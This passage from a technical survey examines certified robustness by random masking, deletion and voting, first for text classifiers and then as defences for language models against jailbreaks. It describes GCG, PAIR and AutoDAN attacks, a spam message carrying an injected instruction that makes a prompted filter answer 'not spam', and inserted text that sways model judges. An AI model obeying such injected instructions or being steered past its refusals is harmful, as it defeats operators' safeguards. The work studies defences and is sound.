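The guarantees of RanMASK and SAFER do not cover the insertion of even one word. Masking preserves the number of words, so no masked copy of a 41-word text can match a masked copy of a 40-word text. If the defender deletes random words instead, the deletions often remove the inserted word and leave a text that could also have come from the original.

*RS-Del* (2023) introduced a certificate based on random deletion, for classifiers with two labels. Its developers used it to detect malicious software. Huang and colleagues extended it to any number of labels and applied it to text. Each variant deletes every word with probability $p_{del}$, independently of the others. If the winning label has a share of at least $\mu_1$ and every other label has at most $\mu_2$, the vote withstands

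$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p_{del}} \left(1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}\right) \right\rfloor$$

edits, where an edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of one word. The brackets mean rounding down. With two labels and a deletion rate of 90 percent, withstanding two edits again takes a share of about 69 percent, and no share is high enough for more than six.

Huang and colleagues compared deletion with masking on five datasets, using RoBERTa as the classifier. They used 1,000 variants to choose the label and another 4,000 to bound its share of the vote at 95 percent confidence. The rate in the table is the proportion of words masked or deleted.

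| Dataset | Average words | Rate | Clean accuracy: no vote | Clean accuracy: masking | Clean accuracy: deletion | Median words certified: masking | Median edits certified: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
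| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 7 | 8 |

The medians are similar, but deletion covers more kinds of edit and therefore more possible texts. For satirical news, it certified a set of texts up to ten billion times larger at the same certified accuracy. It was also about three times as fast because its variants are shorter. For spam and unreliable news, more than half of the texts reached the formula's maximum of six, so a higher deletion rate might have certified more. The best rate appears to depend on the text's length and subject. *AdaptDel* (2025) therefore varies the deletion rate from text to text while keeping the guarantee against all three kinds of edit.

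*Text-CRS* (2023) uses a separate smoothing method for each of synonym replacement, reordering, insertion and deletion. This suits a defender who knows which operation the attacker will use. Huang and colleagues calculated that, for texts longer than two words, its guarantees don't cover even one arbitrary edit, so they left it out of their comparison.

### Why the classifier needs training on altered text

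A certificate needs a high vote share, so the classifier must label most of the variants correctly even when they are missing perhaps nine words in ten. Ordinary training does not prepare it for this. A BERT classifier that Hauser and colleagues had not trained on masked text fell to 76 percent clean accuracy on news texts when 30 percent of the words were masked. RoBERTa, which Zeng and colleagues had trained on masked news stories, reached 91 percent accuracy by voting over copies with 90 percent of the words masked.

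The developers of the main text certificates all train the classifier on the kind of perturbed text it will classify in the vote. Ye and colleagues train on texts with words replaced by random synonyms, Zeng and colleagues on masked texts, and Huang and colleagues on texts with deleted words. Masking suits BERT and RoBERTa particularly well because both were pretrained to predict masked words.

*MaskPure* (2024) instead uses a language model to fill in the masked words before the text reaches the classifier, so the classifier needs no special training. On AG's News with 60 percent of the words masked, *MaskPure* had an accuracy of 94.0 percent, compared with 95.7 percent for RanMASK. The published certificates for both methods have a median of two words at that rate. But *MaskPure* follows Zeng and colleagues' procedure and seems to share its counting error, since it reports one certified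 word with only 10 percent of the words masked.

Alterations that preserve little of the meaning reduce accuracy far more. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tests a classifier that takes both text and images. The vote's accuracy fell from 100 to 76 percent when the defender replaced 10 percent of the text's tokens at random, and to 4 percent when the defender replaced half. If the attacker can only add text at the end, the defender can limit the random replacements to that part. Accuracy was then 89 percent when the defender replaced half of the tokens there.

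Training cannot make up for missing information. On SST-2, RanMASK's accuracy was 91 percent with 40 percent of the words masked and 81 percent with 80 percent masked. At 90 percent it dropped to 50 percent, no better than guessing.

Suppose that a single word determines the label of a review, and that the classifier guesses between two labels when that word is masked. The true label's share is then

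$$\frac{k}{h} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{k}{h}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2h}$$

Certifying the vote against one changed word would require a vote share above $\tfrac{1}{2} + k/h$, which is impossible at any masking rate. The vote should not be certified in this case, because replacing the decisive word with its opposite would change the true label.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Masking and deletion certificates cover any replacement word, whether or not it preserves the meaning. If a film review has a certificate for two words, the vote returns the same label after an attacker changes "superb" to "dreadful" and "love" to "hate", and for some reviews that label would be wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change a text's meaning, and give sentiment as an example. A larger certified limit is therefore more clearly an advantage for detecting spam or unreliable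 news, where the label usually depends on the whole text.

A certificate also doesn't show that the voted label is true. A text that the vote confidently mislabels gets a certificate as easily as one it labels correctly. Certified accuracy excludes such texts, but calculating it requires the true labels, which researchers have for their test data and a defender doesn't have for a new text.

The defender also receives only the attacked text. A certificate for that text still helps, because the limits work in both directions. If it covers two changed words and the attacker changed no more than two, the original has the same voted label. But the attack may have reduced the vote share too far for the received text to earn a certificate. In the 40-word example, the true label needs 69 percent of the vote on the original text to be sure of still winning after two words are changed, and about 88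 percent to ensure that the attacked text can also be certified for two changes. Published certified accuracies start from unattacked texts, so they overstate how often a defender could certify the texts that attackers send.

These guarantees cover a free paraphrase only if it makes very few edits. Translating a sentence into another language and back, for example, can easily exceed a limit of two to eight edits.

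The proof applies only if the system always returns the label with the most votes, so it does not protect an adversarial text that a gate lets through without using the vote. Adding up logits, as Wang and colleagues do, also invalidates the proof, because a single variant containing a changed word can shift the total without limit. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem.

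## Voting over perturbed prompts in large language models

When a language model answers in free text, the defender must turn each answer into a label before counting votes. In a sentiment task, a short program can look for the word "positive" or "negative". For dangerous requests, the labels are usually "complied" and "refused", and the judge that assigns them may be a list of refusal phrases, a second language model or a person. The model and judge together act as the classifier, so the judge's mistakes become wrong votes.

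### Classification by a prompted model

A prompted classifier is open to an attack that BERT is not, because the text it classifies can contain instructions. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a spam filter that asks GPT-3.5 whether a message is spam. The attacker sends a lottery scam with an added instruction that makes the model assess an unrelated text instead, so it answers "not spam". The message's true label is still "spam", so a vote over altered copies has a definite label to recover.

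Voting over masked copies requires a classifier that can handle missing words, but most users cannot retrain a commercial language model. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) has the same model fill in the masked words before it classifies each copy. If too few words remain to guess the rest, the procedure deletes the masks and classifies what is left. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) tests the idea on classifying film reviews and news with Alpaca, and also on harmful requests. Few other methods have been tried on both kinds of task.

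Voting may be less useful with newer models. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) describes language models as highly sensitive to small changes in the input, and uses a prompt to correct the text instead of voting. But *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that synonym replacement and similar edits barely affect Jev, a recent model built to make decisions. If such attacks rarely change a label, voting has few labels to recover, and its errors on ordinary texts matter more. One model is too few to show that newer models in general resist these attacks.

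Some systems vary the instruction but not the text. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) uses eight differently worded prompts for each clinical text. This can help when the model is sensitive to the wording of the question, but every prompt still contains any words an attacker has planted in the text.

*Judged in Company* (2026) proves a related limit for models that grade several items at once, where the verdict on one item depends on the others in the batch. A majority vote over many random batches removes the random variation, but the verdict it settles on may still differ from the one the model gives the item alone.

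Maloyan's (2026) PhD thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, studies attacks that vary the input, but it takes the majority vote over different models rather than altered copies of the input. The models judge the quality of other models' answers, and the attacker inserts text designed to change the verdict. The attack succeeded up to 73.8 percent of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model. With a committee of seven different models, the figure fell to 19.3 percent.

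Voting alone cannot explain that improvement. If seven models each resisted the attack 26 percent of the time, as Gemma did, and erred independently, the attack would fool a majority of them about 92 percent of the time. Maloyan attributes the gain to the variety of models in the committee. Gemma has one vote in seven, so the result depends mostly on how well the other six resist. Gemma was also the most vulnerable open-weight model, so the best single member would be a more demanding baseline.

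Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) warns that a majority vote may then reproduce errors instead of correcting them. It suggests giving better models more weight or removing the weakest before the vote.

### How SmoothLLM works

Most research on voting with language models concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. GCG, a widely studied attack, searches for a string of characters, often meaningless, to add to the end of a harmful request. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that GCG succeeded on 98 percent of requests to Vicuna and 51 percent of requests to Llama 2, both open-weight models. For some kinds of edit, changing 10 percent of the string's characters reduced both figures to below 1 percent.

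SmoothLLM makes several copies of the incoming prompt, typically no more than 20, and alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It can replace scattered characters, insert new ones or overwrite a block of consecutive characters. The edits fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender does not know whether it contains an attack or where. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as harmful or acceptable. If more than half are harmful, the system returns one of the harmful answers; otherwise, including in a tie, it returns one of the acceptable ones.

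With more than six copies and scattered replacements, GCG succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against both models. Even two copies greatly reduced its success rate, to 13.9 percent against Vicuna and 3.1 percent against Llama 2 with 10 percent of the characters replaced.

The Vicuna figure is surprisingly high. The attack should succeed only if the model gives harmful answers to both copies, which would be very rare if it gave one to a single edited copy less than 1 percent of the time. Judging errors may explain part of the gap. Robey and colleagues found that the model often said that heavily edited prompts made no sense, and that several judges, including the one used with GCG, tend to count such replies as harmful.

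SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent, persuasive prose. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

Voting also makes answers to ordinary users' questions less accurate, because the system answers an altered copy of the question. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a vote over 20 copies with 5 percent of the characters altered lowered accuracy from 76.7 to 70.3 percent for Llama 2 and from 77.4 to 71.9 percent for Vicuna.

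Robey and colleagues also tried answering the unaltered prompt unless every perturbed copy produced a harmful answer. They report that this removed the loss in performance on an instruction-following test and gave similar protection. But under the published rule, an attack that failed on nine copies out of ten would still reach the model intact, so the program they tested presumably differed from it.

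### What a vote on refusals recovers

Competent readers would mostly agree on the label of a film review. But whether a chatbot should answer a question about picking locks depends on its operator's policy, and operators could reasonably choose differently. A majority vote on whether the model refuses perturbed copies of a prompt therefore recovers its usual response, which may not be the right one.

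This is enough when the model would refuse the plain request but a brittle string has changed its response, because breaking the string restores the refusal. If the model would have answered the plain request, it will usually answer the altered copies too.

A fluent jailbreak may have no unaltered version for the vote to recover. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) call attacks "semantic" when the harmful content is the meaning of the whole prompt, as in some role-play scenarios. Deleting a short passage does not stop these attacks, and misspelling words leaves their meaning unchanged.

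### The assumption behind the guarantee

Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for $k$-unstable attack strings, which fail if and only if at least $k$ of their characters change. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy. A vote over $N$ independent copies stops the attack if it fails on at least half of them, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of this. To find $\alpha$, they calculate the probability that random edits to the prompt change at least $k$ characters of the string. The figures below come from applying the published formula to a vote over ten copies of the average GCG prompt for Llama 2, which had 168 characters, 95 of them in the string.

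| Changes needed to disable the attack | 5% of characters replaced: one copy | 5% replaced: vote | 10% replaced: one copy | 10% replaced: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 50% | 62% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 1% | under 0.1% | 78% | 99% |

The protection depends heavily on $k$, which the defender does not know for a new prompt. SmoothLLM's guarantee also assumes that the attack stops working on the model after a certain number of edits, whereas the certificates for masking and deletion assume nothing about the model. If a fluent prompt still works after as many misspellings as the defender is willing to make, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the guarantee is useless.

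In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, using the GCG and PAIR attacks. The attack success rate fell quickly over the first few edits and then levelled off above zero. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and levelled off higher than GCG's, as one would expect if PAIR depends more on meaning than on exact characters.

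They replace the strict condition with a probabilistic one, called $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable. After at least $k$ characters of the string have changed, the attack may still succeed with probability up to $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives back the protection that the original condition assumed. For GCG against Llama 2 with scattered replacements, they fitted the curve

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

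The attack's success rate falls below 5 percent when six characters of the attack string are changed. In the paper's example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defender replaces 24. At least six of the replacements almost always fall in the attack string, so the attack fails on a single copy at least about 93 percent of the time. A vote over ten copies, the number the paper suggests, would then stop the attack more than 99.9 percent of the time.

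That last step requires the 5 percent limit to hold for each attack string, but the fitted curve is an average over many strings. If one string in 20 survived nearly all such edits and the rest survived none, the average would also be 5 percent, but the vote would stop only about 95 percent of attacks, however many copies the defender made.

The new condition also has to be re-estimated for each model and attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume the attacker does not adapt to the defence, so their guarantee does not cover an attacker who searches for strings that still work after editing.

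### Rewriting the prompt

Changing a prompt's framing may work better against fluent attacks than changing its characters. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) had the model itself rewrite each copy in one of seven ways, including paraphrasing, summarising and translating it into French. They also trained a small network to choose which kinds of rewriting to use for each prompt.

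The tests used 50 harmful requests and the attacks GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, the last of which refines handwritten jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Vicuna. The last column gives the percentage of requirements in ordinary instructions that the model met.

| Defence | GCG: static | PAIR: static | AutoDAN: static | PAIR: adaptive | AutoDAN: adaptive | Ordinary instructions |
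|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 90% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, replacements | 0% | 46% | 56% | 48% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Translation | 8% | 46% | 48% | 72% | 74% | 30.1% |
| Paraphrase | 12% | 40% | 52% | 64% | 66% | 40.7% |
| Summary | 4% | 28% | 28% | 38% | 46% | 29.1% |
| Learned choice | 2% | 20% | 26% | 34% | 42% | 44.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 28% | 60% | 22.9% |

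Summarizing was the most effective single rewrite. Ji and colleagues suggest that a summary can drop the fictional setting that misled the model. A faithful translation keeps that setting, which may be why translation did little against adaptive attacks. In Dong and colleagues' experiments on classification, however, back-translation was the best generator.

The learned choice preserved usefulness far better than SmoothLLM did. Its training included GCG and PAIR prompts, as well as instructions from the same collection as the usefulness test, so AutoDAN is the better check on how it handles new attacks. The learned choice cut AutoDAN's success by 74 percent in the static test but by only 53 percent in the adaptive test, where the attacker knew the defence.

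Erase-and-Check deletes more and more of the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. It rejects the prompt if any version triggers the filter, rather than taking a majority vote. If the attacker has added a string to the end, one of the deletions should leave only the plain request. But ordinary prompts also get many chances to cause a false alarm, which fits the low score on ordinary instructions. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also removes parts of the prompt, but at random, and aims to prove a guarantee.

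Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine the two approaches. Their system damages random characters or words in each copy, rewrites the copy into normal language, and takes a vote on whether the model complied or refused. If the vote favours complying, the model answers the original question, so ordinary users do not get an answer to a garbled one. They report better protection and usefulness than earlier defences, including under adaptive attack.

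Their guarantee applies to any vote of this kind. To refuse a harmful prompt with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, it is enough that the share of copies refused satisfies

$$\alpha \geq \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}}$$

For 95 percent success with ten copies, the condition requires a refusal share of 89 percent. An exact binomial calculation shows that about 70 percent is enough, so the condition is safe but stricter than necessary. It also doesn't establish whether damaging and rewriting a fluent jailbreak makes the model refuse most copies, which is the main practical question.

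### Comparing answers to detect an attack

Zhang and colleagues' JailGuard makes eight variants of the prompt and measures how much the model's answers differ, without labeling most of them. The answers should differ greatly if an attack works on only some variants, and should be similar if the prompt is an ordinary question.

To compare the answers, JailGuard turns each one into a vector and calculates its similarity to every answer in the set. It rescales these similarities to add up to 1, which gives each answer a profile. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between every pair of profiles and flags the prompt if any divergence reaches a threshold, set at 0.02 for text prompts to GPT-3.5. In the spam example, the divergence was 1.12. Because eight refusals look alike, JailGuard also flags the prompt if the model refuses every variant.

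This can detect that the spam filter's answer is unstable, but it does not determine whether the message is spam. It can also miss an attack that still works after every edit, since the answers may then agree.

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 11,000 text and image prompts covering 15 kinds of attack. Its accuracy on text was 86.14 percent, at least 11.81 points higher than that of the earlier methods they compared it with. Accuracy did not fall much when they used four variants instead of eight.

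JailGuard's reported accuracy on ordinary prompts is more than 80 percent, so it could flag almost one in five of them. If one in every hundred prompts were an attack, that would mean nearly 20 false alarms per attack.

### Newer models and the cost of many calls

Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, semantic smoothing, self-denoising and three other defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and focused on fluent attacks. All three voting methods rested on assumptions that these attacks violated. In one case study, altering characters raised the attacks' success rate. The success rate against Erase-and-Check was the same however much of the prompt's ending it deleted.

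The attackers in this study did not know which defence was in place, and their prompts were already public, so the failures did not require an attack designed against the vote. Pratap and colleagues also found that, for a given type of attack, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence, as one would expect if a vote mostly restores a model's existing tendency to refuse.

Voting also multiplies the computation needed for every answer. A prompted classifier may write only one word per copy, but a chatbot may write several hundred. If a language model rewrites each copy and another judges each answer, ten copies take 30 calls, and systems that then answer the original prompt need one more.

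Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker does most of the computing, because GCG makes about 256,000 queries to find one string. A vote over 20 copies takes about 13,000 times fewer queries. But the attacker may be able to reuse a string after finding it once, whereas the defender has to run the vote on every prompt, including the harmless ones.

Voting over very few copies saves money but gives little evidence of what the model would do on most copies. Under the two-sided 95 percent confidence test that Pratap and colleagues describe, even unanimous answers from fewer than six copies cannot establish a majority, and with ten copies, at least nine must agree.
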